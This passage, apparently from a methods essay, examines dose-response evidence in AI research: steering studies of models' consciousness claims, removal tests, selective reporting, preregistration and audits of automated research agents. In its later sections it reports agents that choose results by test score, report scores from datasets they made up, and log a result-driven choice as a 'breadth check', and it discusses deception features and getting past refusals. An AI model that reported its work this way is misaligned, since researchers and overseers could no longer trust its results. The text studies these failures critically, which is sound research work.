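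This fits the claim that training ties talk of minds to talk of harm. But the dose is instruction tuning as a whole, and the measured response is an angle, not a denial. The tests also treat the 32 layers as separate observations, although they all come from one pair of models. A more direct check would be to ask the base model the rating questions. If the claim is right, its answers should match those of the tuned model with the safety direction removed. The prompts would need care, because base models continue text instead of answering questions.

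### A graded curve for deception features

Berg and colleagues used a graded intervention that is even less like varying the amount of training. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own act of focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment. During these conversations, they steered six sparse autoencoder features whose labels concerned deception or role-play. The steering strength ranged from −0.6 (suppression) to +0.6 (amplification), with ten random seeds at each setting.

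The model nearly always said it was conscious when any one of the six features was suppressed, and said so much less often when the feature was amplified. Each point on a curve represents ten answers, so its rate can change only in steps of 10 percentage points. Berg and colleagues also steered random groups of two to four features, running 50 trials with suppression and 50 with amplification. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the suppression trials and 16% of the amplification trials.

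Those rates correspond to 48 and 8 answers out of 50, which gives z = 8.06. The paper reports the same z for the six individual curves, but it comes from comparing the two ends and doesn't test for a trend. The difference between the ends is still far too large to be chance.

Berg and colleagues point out that if the model were role-playing when it claimed to be conscious, amplifying role-play should have produced more claims rather than fewer. They suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies being conscious. They also tested the features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it did better under suppression in 28 of 29 categories. This suggests that the features affect truthfulness more generally. But the comparison does not show whether suppression,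 amplification or both changed the score relative to the unsteered model. If the unsteered model scored above 0.44, both interventions made it less truthful.

Two further checks limit what we can conclude from the curve about safety training. In the first, suppressing the features had little or no systematic effect on violent, toxic, sexual, political or self-harm content, so it did not simply switch off the model's safety training. Removing the safety direction in the study by Kim and colleagues does make models answer harmful requests. Both interventions increased claims of consciousness despite this difference, and neither result shows how, if at all, safety training affects those claims. The second check used three control prompts that did not ask the model to focus on itself. The model reported no experience whether the features were suppressed or amplified, so suppressing them isn't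 enough to produce such reports without the self-referential prompt.

When the features were amplified, the model sometimes wrote that it was denying awareness because it had been trained to. These answers are not evidence about its training, especially if the features do what their labels suggest, because amplifying them would then have made the model more likely to deceive.

Berg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the features from a partial reversal of the fine-tuning that teaches models to deny being conscious. They write that this will require base models and comparisons between models with different fine-tuning. They also don't claim that the models are conscious. A model might produce first-person descriptions of experience by drawing on human writing, without representing this internally as role-play.

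### What the direction represents

Šekrst thinks that last possibility is the explanation. If the model isn't representing its claims as a performance, suppressing features for deception and role-play is weak evidence about whether those claims are honest. Her objection to the consciousness direction is more general. Kim and colleagues built it from the difference between affirming and denying responses, so it represents a tendency to give one kind of answer. If adding it produces that answer, this shows that the answer depends on the tendency, but not that it depends on any state the answer describes.

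Šekrst argues that a self-report counts as evidence about an internal state only if researchers identify the state independently of the report, change it while keeping the prompt fixed, and see whether the report changes. Her example of a test that meets this requirement in a narrow domain comes from Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. He inserted the representation of a known concept into models' activations, and under favourable conditions the models noticed about 20% of the time. Her requirement applies equally to denials and affirmations, and she concludes that neither currently counts as evidence about a model's inner states.

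The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect most of the study by Kim and colleagues, which sets aside whether models are conscious and asks how their claims of consciousness relate to their other answers. A direction for giving a certain kind of answer is a reasonable tool for studying that relationship, provided that it doesn't also affect something else.

The ratings suggest that the steering direction might make a model give high ratings to everything, since such a direction would produce a very similar table. After steering, all six averages were between 6.8 and 7.6, whether the question was about humans, animals or technology. People gave technology 1.86, almost the same as the unmodified models did, so steering moved the models' technology ratings about five points away from people's. Only the ratings for animals moved closer to people's.

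On 95 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll, steering brought the models' answers closer to people's. On a scale from −1 to +1, belief in life after death rose from −0.73 to +0.53, compared with +0.61 among people. But people also leaned towards the positive end on the other two examples that Kim and colleagues highlight, belief in God and a sense of control over one's life, so a general shift towards positive answers would look like a return to human beliefs on all three. Asking the steered models whether technology is durable, or choosing items on which most people disagree, would help show whether steering moved the models towards human beliefs or towards positive answers in general.

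The researchers also partly chose the size of the effect. They kept only settings that raised the models' ratings of their own consciousness by 2 to 7 points on a separate set of questions, and favoured those with larger effects. A large increase in the main ratings of the model itself was therefore almost guaranteed. For the same reason, the finding that steering had roughly twice the effect of removing the safety direction applies only to the settings chosen and doesn't show which cause is stronger.

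The labels of the deception features raise a similar doubt. One of the six features in the study by Berg and colleagues concerned instructions to stay in a role by concealing an artificial nature. Such a feature might be active in text about being artificial, so amplifying it could simply produce more sentences about being a machine. The sample answers are compatible with this. They are often only a few words long when the features are suppressed, while many are longer descriptions of programs and algorithms when the features are amplified.

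### An experiment that varies the safety training

To test the original claim, researchers would start from one base model and change only the fine-tuning data. Every run could use the same 20,000 ordinary dialogues plus 5,000 further examples. In the zero arm, all 5,000 would be neutral, such as questions about cooking and travel. Three series would then replace some of the neutral examples:

- **Refusals only:** 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 refusals of harmful requests, none of which mention the model's own mind.
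- **Refusals and denials:** the same refusals, plus 50, 100, 200 or 400 answers in which the assistant denies being conscious.
- **Denials only:** 50, 100, 200 or 400 such denials and no refusals.

The total stays at 25,000 examples, so every arm gets an equal amount of training, as long as the researchers also match the lengths of the examples. (Refusals are often short.) With four runs per arm, the thirteen arms need 52 runs, which is feasible with a small model. The explanations predict different curves for the rate of denial:

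| Explanation | Refusals only | Refusals and denials | Denials only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning to refuse also teaches denial | Rises | Rises | Flat |
| The model copies examples of denial | Flat | Rises | Rises |
| Denial requires both kinds of example | Flat | Rises | Flat |
| Any fine-tuning has this effect | Flat | Flat | Flat |

If any fine-tuning produces denial, the model in the zero arm should already deny more often than the base model. The claim is most interesting if denial is a side effect of teaching a model to be harmless. If the model instead denies because developers put denials in the training data, the rest of the safety training is irrelevant.

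Researchers first need to remove any denials of consciousness from the ordinary dialogues. At the rate Šekrst measured, the supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contains the phrase "as an AI language model" about 1,700 times. Not all of these sentences deny consciousness, but ordinary dialogues taken from such a collection could easily put denials in the zero arm. The experiment might then find a flat curve because even the zero arm had enough denials to produce the full effect.

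Researchers should choose the questions with the same care. Llama models hardly ever denied having preferences or experiences in DeTure's survey, whose final questionnaire encouraged open reflection, but Llama 3.3 70B never reported an experience under the control prompts used by Berg and colleagues. Researchers should therefore fix several versions of the question in advance, ask them with and without the chat format, and count denials, assertions and expressions of uncertainty separately. Without separate counts, a model that moves from "yes" to "I don't know" could be mistaken for one that has learned to deny.

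Researchers could also use the same 52 models to test the proxy by removing the safety direction from each one and asking the questions again. If removal simulates the absence of safety training, the rate of denial afterwards should match the zero arm at every dose. They could also run the experiment in reverse by giving the most heavily trained models increasing amounts of neutral data, like the benign examples that Dubiński and colleagues used after training on insecure code.

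### Producing a behaviour and abolishing it

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it eliminates the behaviour. Steering curves test only whether a direction is sufficient, and only for the prompts and strengths in the experiment. A direction that passes this test may still not be necessary.

Suppose researchers look for a consciousness direction by comparing texts that affirm consciousness with texts that deny it. The affirming texts score 1 unit higher on a component that the model uses to answer questions about its consciousness. They are also less formal, and score 3 units higher on an informality component that has no influence on those answers. The difference between the two groups is (1, 3), and scaling it to length 1 gives

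v = (1, 3)/√10 ≈ (0.32, 0.95).

Adding αv raises the component that matters by 0.32α, so claims of consciousness increase with the dose and the dose-response curve looks excellent. But a prompt of average formality might score 1 on that component and 0 on informality. Its projection onto v has length 0.32, so removing that projection lowers the relevant component by only 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.1. About 90% of the component remains, and the answer will probably not change. The researchers have found a direction that can produce the behaviour, but it mostly represents informality.

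In a necessity check, researchers remove the part of the activation that lies along the direction throughout the model's answer, then test whether the behaviour becomes less common. Subtracting a fixed amount is not an adequate substitute, because it can change the answer to a prompt that did not involve the direction. If the strength along the direction is 2 for one prompt and 0 for another, removal makes both strengths 0, while subtracting 3 makes them −1 and −3.

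Berg and colleagues suppressed features by adding a negative multiple of them, so their curve doesn't test whether the features are necessary, as setting them to zero would. Kim and colleagues removed the safety direction, and the models' ratings of their own minds rose, which shows that the direction helps to keep those ratings low. We can't tell whether removing it abolished the effect of safety training, because we don't know what ratings the models would have given without that training.

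They added the consciousness direction but report no test of removing it. They suggest that suppressing a model's claims about its own consciousness may contribute to its lower ratings for animals and its weaker belief in God, but say this causal pathway remains untested. One test would be to remove the safety direction while holding the consciousness component at its original value. If the pathway runs through that component, the animal ratings and the belief in God should not change.

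### Controls for a necessity test

Removing a direction can also produce a misleading positive result. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied a case where the cause of a model's answer was known. Multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. The models mentioned the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the cue still influenced the internal computation behind those explanations.

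In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found directions that represented the named option accurately (R² = 0.95 on new questions). Erasing them changed the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation, but only by 0.28% as much as naming a different option did. The change was still statistically clear, and in all three repetitions it exceeded the effect of random directions that matched the typical variation of the activations.

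A stricter control undermined the result. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels recording which option the cue had named, then fitted new directions by the same procedure. Erasing these directions reproduced 61–76% of the effect, although they carried no information about the cue. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure and the data rather than the cue. The same control would suit the consciousness direction, with the "affirming" and "denying" labels shuffled.

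Removal can also produce edits of unequal size, because it takes out only what is already there. The edits were about equal in the comparison with scrambled labels, but edits along random directions in the same model were about 1.9 times as large as those along the cue directions. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the activation along the cue direction with its value under a different cue. The result met every criterion he had set in advance, but the edit was about three times as large as for the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as for the random ones, so its size might explain the larger effect.

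Even a perfect pass would have left the cause unclear. The answer being explained was always the option named in the original cue, so changing the cue changed both which option the expert preferred and whether the expert agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh notes that the design can't separate these two changes.

He concludes from a failed control only that the claim is "not established" for the direction, place and strength tested. The same caution applies to denials of consciousness. If removing a direction left the denials unchanged, other parts of the model might have compensated, or safety training might produce the denials without involving that direction.

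## How leaving out failed tests produces a false gradient

Readers can only take a failed control into account if researchers publish it. Suppose researchers train one model at each of five doses, and the rates of harmful answers, from the lowest dose to the highest, are 4%, 6%, 3%, 7% and 9%. If they leave out the middle dose, the published curve rises at every step. The published numbers are all accurate, but they show a cleaner gradient than the full results do.

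### Choices that researchers can make after seeing the results

Selective reporting means choosing which doses, models, measures or analyses to report according to how their results came out. Many of the experiments described earlier would have given a different impression if the researchers had published only some of their results:

| Choice | A partial report could have shown | The other results |
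| --- | --- | --- |
| Doses | Ouyang and colleagues: at 75% incorrect data, obvious errors did more harm than subtle ones | At 90%, subtle errors did more |
| Cut-off | Li and colleagues: steered models became less toxic with up to 10% 4chan text | Toxicity rose again at higher doses |
| Models | bamdad: strong steering cost Mistral 5 points on a knowledge test | Qwen lost all its points |
| Questions | Dubiński and colleagues: misalignment rose steadily on some questions | On others it peaked and then declined |
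| Measures | Friedrich and colleagues: nudity in the pictures followed the share of unsafe training images | Hate and self-harm did not |
| Layers | Cacioli: a rising curve at layer 5 of Llama | A flat curve at layer 23 |
| Steering strengths | Pinto: a nearly complete effect at a strength of 30 | Almost no effect at 43 |

Researchers can produce a false gradient without intending to deceive. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), a paper on natural language processing, uses the statisticians' image of a "garden of forking paths". Researchers who have already seen the data make decisions that seem sensible, but they would have made different, equally sensible ones if the results had been different. For example, they may drop the 25% arm because its answers look odd, without noticing that they wouldn't have read those answers if the arm had fitted the curve.

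### Exploration, fabrication, error and secrecy

Researchers who look at twenty measures and find one that rises with the dose have done exploratory work if they write that they looked at twenty. If they mention only the one that rises, they have reported selectively, and readers can't take the other nineteen into account.

Fabrication means publishing results that no run produced. Selective reporting is harder to spot because anyone who repeats the analysis from the raw data will get the published numbers. An honest error makes a number wrong for reasons unrelated to what the number shows. For example, the health table in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues repeats the finance figures. Honest errors should hurt a claim as often as they help it, unless the researchers check only the results they dislike.

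Evaluators may also have to keep some details secret. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold material such as test questions about weapons or methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, but still describe how they made and checked the test. They withhold this material because somebody could misuse it, whatever the test's result. That would rarely justify leaving out a dose, since an attacker learns nothing useful from the rate of harmful answers at 25% bad data.

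### How often noise looks like a gradient

If the dose has no effect and researchers train one model at each of five doses, the results fall in random order. The chance that they rise at every step is 1 in 120, or 0.8%, as calculated earlier.

If the researchers may drop one inconvenient dose, 17 of the 120 possible orders, or 14.2%, can show a steady rise. These are the perfect order, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the 16 orders made by moving one of its results to a different position, since dropping the moved result leaves the other four rising. Each of the five results can move to four new positions, which makes 20 moves. Four of these are duplicates, because there are four pairs of neighbours and each pair can be swapped by moving either result. For example, moving the 2 past the 3 gives the same order as moving the 3 past the 2.

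Readers who don't know about the fifth dose will see four doses in rising order. They will calculate the chance of getting this order by luck as 1 in 24, or 4.2%, which is less than a third of the true figure.

Researchers can also choose among measures. If they have 20 independent measures and keep all five doses, each measure has a 1/120 chance of being in perfect order, so the chance that at least one is in perfect order is 1 − (119/120)²⁰, or 15.4%. If they may also drop one dose, chosen separately for each measure, each measure's chance of showing a rising curve is 17/120, and the chance of finding at least one such curve is 1 − (103/120)²⁰, or 95.3%.

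| What the researchers may leave out | Orders that qualify | One measure | At least one of 20 measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.8% | 15.4% |
| The highest dose | 5 | 4.2% | 57.3% |
| Any one dose | 17 | 14.2% | 95.3% |
| Any two doses | 78 | 65.0% | Almost 100% |

Real measures usually overlap. If all 20 were versions of the same score, they would rise and fall together, and the chance of finding a false gradient with one dropped dose would be 14.2% instead of 95.3%. Most real cases fall between these two figures.

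Training three models per dose would not change the table, because the averages of three runs also fall in random order when the dose has no effect. Adding a dose would change it, because the results at six doses have a 1 in 720 chance of rising in perfect order by chance alone. With 20 measures and nothing dropped, at least one false gradient would appear 2.7% of the time.

Repeating only the disappointing runs has a similar effect to dropping them. Suppose the researchers find one of five doses out of place, suspect a bug, train that model again and keep the new result. If dose has no effect, the new result is equally likely to land in any of six positions relative to the five old ones, and only one of these puts the curve in order. Of the 120 possible orders, 16 have a single dose out of place, so repeating that run raises the chance of a perfect rise from 1/120 = 0.8% to (1 + 16/6)/120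 = 3.1%. The suspicion may be reasonable, but the researchers would need to check the runs that fit the pattern for bugs too.

### Leaving out the model without safety measures

Leaving out the zero dose can make a harmful treatment look helpful. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and a company fine-tunes copies of it on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples of safe behaviour. The copies comply with 12%, 9% and 6% of harmful requests. Every dose made the model worse, but without the original model's result, the safety examples seem to work because compliance falls as the dose rises.

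FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has argued for publishing both sides of this comparison. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call the safety measures "mitigations", which include training a model to refuse and filtering its inputs or outputs. A model with mitigations that gives few dangerous answers may lack the knowledge, or it may be refusing to share it. If it is refusing, the danger returns as soon as somebody gets around the refusals, for example by fine-tuning the model or stealing a copy from before the mitigations.

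They illustrated this in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version for the public. They had no access to models without mitigations, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions that were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then turned the questions into requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make:

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
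| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Three of these models look about equally safe in the last column, but o1 had far more knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so an attacker who got around the refusals would gain more from o1. The table doesn't show how much effect the mitigations had, because no model appears both with and without them.

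The untreated arm can be hard to build because developers may teach a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same round of training, which can leave no earlier version without mitigations. Bowen and colleagues recommend making a separate "helpful-only" model in such cases, but that model may differ in other ways. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with mitigations scored higher than the version without. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the fine-tuning used to make helpful-only models may weaken them. Anyone who saw only the results without mitigations would then have underestimated what o1 could do.

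When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without mitigations. Google had published only results with mitigations for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had published only results from a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Bowen and colleagues call publishing only one kind of result selective reporting. However, their survey doesn't show that any company chose which kind to publish after seeing its results, and Anthropic presumably published the less flattering kind.

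### Fixing the test before the results

Researchers can rule out most of these choices by writing down the plan before they see any results, which is called preregistration. For the fifteen-run experiment, the plan could fit on one page:

- **Dose ladder:** 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% bad advice, with three seeds at each dose. The researchers will plot all five doses.
- **Success rule:** The claim passes if a Jonckheere-Terpstra test gives a p-value below 0.005 and the average rate at 100% is at least 5 percentage points above the rate at 0%. The 200 questions, the judge and the treatment of unreadable answers are part of the rule.
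- **List of runs:** The researchers will publish a line for every run they start, including pilots and crashes. They will replace a run only if it crashes before anyone has measured its answers.

The list of measures, doses and seeds lets readers calculate how many results the researchers could choose from. Twenty measures, five doses and three seeds make 300 results. If a paper reports one measure at four doses, with all three seeds, its readers see 12 of the 300, or 4%.

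The threshold of 0.005 comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which uses it for new causal claims in experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance. According to the paper, choices about model settings, prompts, data preparation and analysis often stay hidden, and researchers often fail to report departures from their plans. Even with this threshold, researchers need to list the measures they tested, because at least one of 20 independent measures would pass by chance 9.5% of the time.

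STREAM, the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, applies similar ideas to the reports that companies publish with new models. It covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers must state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusion about a model's capabilities or risk. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

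In the standard's invented example, a company tells the British and American government institutes for AI testing which results would put its model in a higher risk tier. The results must meet at least three of five conditions, which include the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and testers getting past its safeguards in at least 40% of attempts. The company may change its interpretation later, as long as it says so.

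STREAM also asks developers to publish results under different test conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, or to state that they ran no such tests. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking.

Requiring a developer to say what would have changed its conclusion prevents selective reporting only if someone outside the company received those conditions beforehand. Otherwise, the developer can invent the conditions after seeing the results and still earn partial credit. Read literally, the rule even gives full credit to a developer who states that it registered nothing.

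*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion, though all three came out before the standard and practice may have changed since. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but no rule for combining them. Without such a rule, a developer whose model crosses two thresholds out of five can call the result reassuring or worrying.

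Dose-response studies also need a rule for combining results. If the average rises with dose but one question reverses and the contrast with the placebo arm is weak, the study could count as a success or a failure, depending on who decides and when.

### A study that kept its failed test

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a hint in the prompt influences a model when its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint. They replayed the same recorded reasoning in Qwen3-32B after two different prompts. One presented an answer as a hint, and the other contained the same words but described them as unrelated text. They took part of the difference between the two sets of activations and added multiples of it to the run with the unrelated text. They measured the response as the change in the average log probability of the words in the hinted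 answer.

They developed the test on 25 logic questions, with these results:

| Dose | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in log probability | −0.0048 | +0.0021 | +0.0041 | +0.0057 | +0.0070 |

The results on the logic questions did not establish that the chosen direction had a larger effect than a random direction of equal length, although the response rose over four doses and reversed when the dose was negative. At a dose of 1, the chosen direction's effect was larger by 0.0060, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.0119.

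The neat curve adds little to this comparison. When the added vector is small, its effect is roughly proportional to the dose, so any direction that raises the log probability slightly at a dose of 1 should raise it by about half as much at 0.5 and lower it at −0.5. About half of all random directions would produce a rising line like this one. The 1 in 120 figure applies to separate training runs, each with its own noise, not to several strengths of one vector in one model.

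Hu and colleagues then fixed the doses, the controls and a success rule before looking at the results for 20 maths and 62 health questions:

| Quantity | Needed for full success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect at a dose of 1 | Positive | −0.0022 |
| Slope from 0 to 1 | Positive | −0.0022 |
| Effect at a dose of −0.5 | Negative | −0.0008 |
| Difference from a random direction | Positive | −0.0020 |

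The rule also required a positive effect in both subjects, but the effect was −0.0044 for maths and almost exactly zero for health. All four confidence intervals in the table included zero. Hu and colleagues report that the test failed.

They later noticed that the direction raised the log probability for some questions and lowered it for others. The model's gradients correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall for 73 of the 82 questions (89%). Always guessing that it would fall would have been right for 55 questions (67%). The gradient measures the effect of a very small push in the same direction, so its accuracy for a slightly larger push is not very surprising.

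A selective report could have combined the logic curve with the 89% figure and left out the failed test. Hu and colleagues instead say that the 89% comes from an analysis they chose after the failure and that it still needs independent confirmation. They also list what they had fixed beforehand and what they had already seen for each experiment. But they don't claim to have preregistered the whole project, so readers have to trust them about the order of events. Readers could check that order if someone else held a dated copy of the success rule.

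### Preregistration and exploratory work

Critics of preregistration object that it hampers exploratory work. Researchers who steer a model for the first time don't know which layer to use or how strongly to push, so their plan would be a guess. They might fix five doses and discover that all of them lie on the plateau. One speaker in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), which is written as a dialogue, also brings up how fast the field moves.

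The usual reply, which *Preregistering NLP Research* also gives, is that exploratory work doesn't need preregistration. Researchers can try every layer and measure they like, as long as they label the results as exploratory. They then preregister a second study, which can be small, to test the patterns they found. If they searched 20 measures and picked a false gradient, the chance that it rises in perfect order again in five new runs is 1 in 120, because they can no longer choose among measures.

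Another part of the study by Hu and colleagues followed this pattern. They tried to repair cases in which rewording a question had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, by making one component's output more like its output for the original wording. In their first test, which covered all rewordings, including harmless ones, they found no clear benefit for any of the three types.

Hu and colleagues found, while exploring the data, that the change tended to help when the rewording had hurt the model and to do damage when the rewording had helped. They therefore wrote a new rule for choosing the component, based only on errors, and tested it on rewordings of 250 questions they hadn't used before. The change repaired 13 of 27 errors, while 108 random changes of equal size repaired none. They still publish the negative first test, and they note that each type of rewording had only 6 to 11 errors,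 fewer than the 20 they had set as the minimum for a firm interpretation.

Fixed rules are harder to write when developers judge a model's risk from many kinds of evidence. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to work this way. They recommend that developers publish a provisional list of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than expected, without committing to act on them. Developers could still change their minds, but outsiders could see that they had.

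## Detecting omitted tests from papers, logs and reruns

A list of planned tests published in advance is useful only if somebody later compares it with the results. Many studies have no such list, so a checker has to look for missing tests in other ways. Which omissions they can find depends on their access. Most readers have only the paper, some also have the logs and code, and a few can rerun part of the work.

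### From the paper alone

If the registered plan for the fifteen-run experiment lists five doses and the paper plots four, one dose is missing from the paper. If there is no registered plan, readers can compare the paper with an earlier draft or a web version, though this is a weaker check. Two parts of one paper can also be inconsistent, as Fukui's abstract and methods section are about preregistration.

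These comparisons miss anything that happened before the plan or the first draft. Researchers might try twenty measures in a pilot, register the one that gave the best result and then reuse the pilot's runs as the main experiment. The paper would match the plan even though the researchers had chosen the measure for its result in those same runs.

A gap in the doses is another clue. If a paper reports 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 50% bad data, readers can ask what happened at 30%. Similarly, if the methods section mentions fifteen models but the results show three seeds at each of four doses, three models are unaccounted for. But many omissions leave no gap. As calculated earlier, 16 of the 120 possible orders of five results become a steady rise when researchers drop one dose. In half of these, dropping the lowest or the highest dose is enough, and the remaining doses look like a complete series.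 Gaps can also have innocent causes, such as a crashed run or a spent budget.

With many studies on one question, a checker can look at the distribution of their p-values. If there is no effect and nobody selects, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a fifth of those below 0.05 should also be below 0.01. A real effect pushes them towards zero. These are the shares among significant results, assuming an ordinary two-sided test:

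| Situation | p below 0.01 | p between 0.04 and 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect, one test per study | 20% | 20% |
| No effect, smallest of 20 p-values reported | 28% | 13% |
| Real effect, 80% chance of detecting it | 74% | 3% |

Researchers who try one analysis after another and stop at the first p-value below 0.05 produce a different pattern, with many p-values just under the threshold. Those who try every analysis and report the smallest p-value produce the pattern in the second row of the table, which looks much like a weak real effect. The method therefore detects some kinds of search better than others. It also needs dozens of comparable studies, and it can't identify which of them omitted tests.

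Checking for a cluster of p-values just under 0.05 fails altogether for small training experiments. With one run at each of five doses, a test based on the order of the results can produce only two p-values below 0.05. A rise at every step gives 0.008, and a rise with one pair of neighbours swapped gives 0.042. Four different swaps are possible, so if the intervention has no effect, four fifths of the false positives would land at 0.042. Honest studies would therefore produce a cluster just under the threshold.

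Reviewing the quality of the reported analysis doesn't help much either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave datasets to coding agents, which are language models that write and run analysis code on their own. For each of four research questions, half of the agents got a prompt describing one prior belief, such as opposition to immigration, and half got a prompt describing the opposing belief. Every agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. The two groups reached different conclusions from the same data, but a separate AI system found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, voting in groups of three, passed 78% of a sample of 40 reports.

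The reviewers had to decide from a summary of each analysis whether it contained a serious mistake. Choosing one sound analysis out of 100 because of its result is not such a mistake, and the summaries did not include the other 99.

### From logs and code

The agents in this experiment logged every model they fitted, so Miao and colleagues could see where the conclusions diverged. In the first of ten rounds, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew with each round, as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it widened again when each agent picked its final analysis. A checker with only the list of fitted models could correct for that final choice, but correcting for the earlier rounds would require knowing what the agent would have tried if its first results had been different.

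*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), an early audit of automated research systems, examined how they choose what to report. It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers. Both are now old. The model that originally wrote code for The AI Scientist v2 had been withdrawn before the audit, so the researchers had to replace it.

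Careful machine-learning researchers choose between methods using validation data and look at the test data only once, at the end. Choosing by test score is a form of selective reporting, because the winner's score is partly luck. To find out whether the two systems did this, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects. The candidates had a clear order, with the best one scoring highest on training, validation and test data. They then swapped the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and the worst candidate had the best, and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

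| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, inverted test scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

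Both systems changed their choices, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate about half the time. The published p-values are too small, because the test treats all 200 choices in each column as independent when they are ten repeated choices for each of only 20 projects. But a shift from 0% to 49% is hard to explain by chance.

The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates the published numbers, which depends on the size of the test. If five equally good methods have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on 10,000 examples, as in these projects, the best score will be about half a point too high on average. If five models each give harmful answers 6% of the time and researchers collect 200 answers from each, the highest measured rate will be about 2 points too high on average. Both figures assume that the errors are independent. This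 selection therefore inflates results more in small behavioural tests than in large benchmarks.

Luo and colleagues then asked whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such problems. For each of four problems, they prepared 200 projects, half of which had it. The model saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. These are the results for selection by test score:

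| What the model saw | Correct overall | Real cases flagged | Clean projects wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper alone | 53.5% | 32% | 25% |
| Paper, logs and code | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the model did little better than guessing, which would have been right half of the time. Adding logs and code doubled the share of real cases it caught, with hardly any change in false alarms. Even so, a flag is weak evidence, because a project with the problem was only 67/27 ≈ 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as a clean one. If 10% of projects have the problem, about 22% of flagged projects would have it, compared with 12% when the model sees only the paper.

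Accuracy rose more for data leakage, where test data gets into training, from 45.5% to 80%. However, Luo and colleagues had to create cases of leakage by editing the code and the logs, and these may be easier to spot than natural ones. They recommend that journals require both logs and code. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes, because no condition included one without the other.

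### Tracing each number to a run

Logs also help identify misattributed numbers, which are accurate measurements of something other than what the paper claims. In another part of the audit, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a dataset. No method could then score much above 80% or 70%, respectively, on the test data without cheating, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs.

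In those runs the system had made up its own dataset or used only part of the one it received, rather than training on the test data, and the papers did not always mention this. A perfect score exposed the problem, but a score attributed to the wrong dataset can also look normal. Agent Laboratory once reported 66% where the highest achievable score was 70%, and only in the logs was it clear that it had measured this on a dataset it had made up.

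In a dose-response study, a checker could trace every point on the curve back to a training run, its data and its saved answers. To find omitted tests, the checker could start from the finished runs and look for any that contributed to no point on the curve. Each of those runs needs an explanation.

A system's recorded reasons for its choices are less trustworthy than its record of runs. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked a coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna how immigration affects public support for welfare. The agent tried six measures of support and led with the one that had "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, it described the comparison as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". When the researchers reran the agent on other versions of the data, they found that its choice depended heavily on the results.

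### Replaying the analyst

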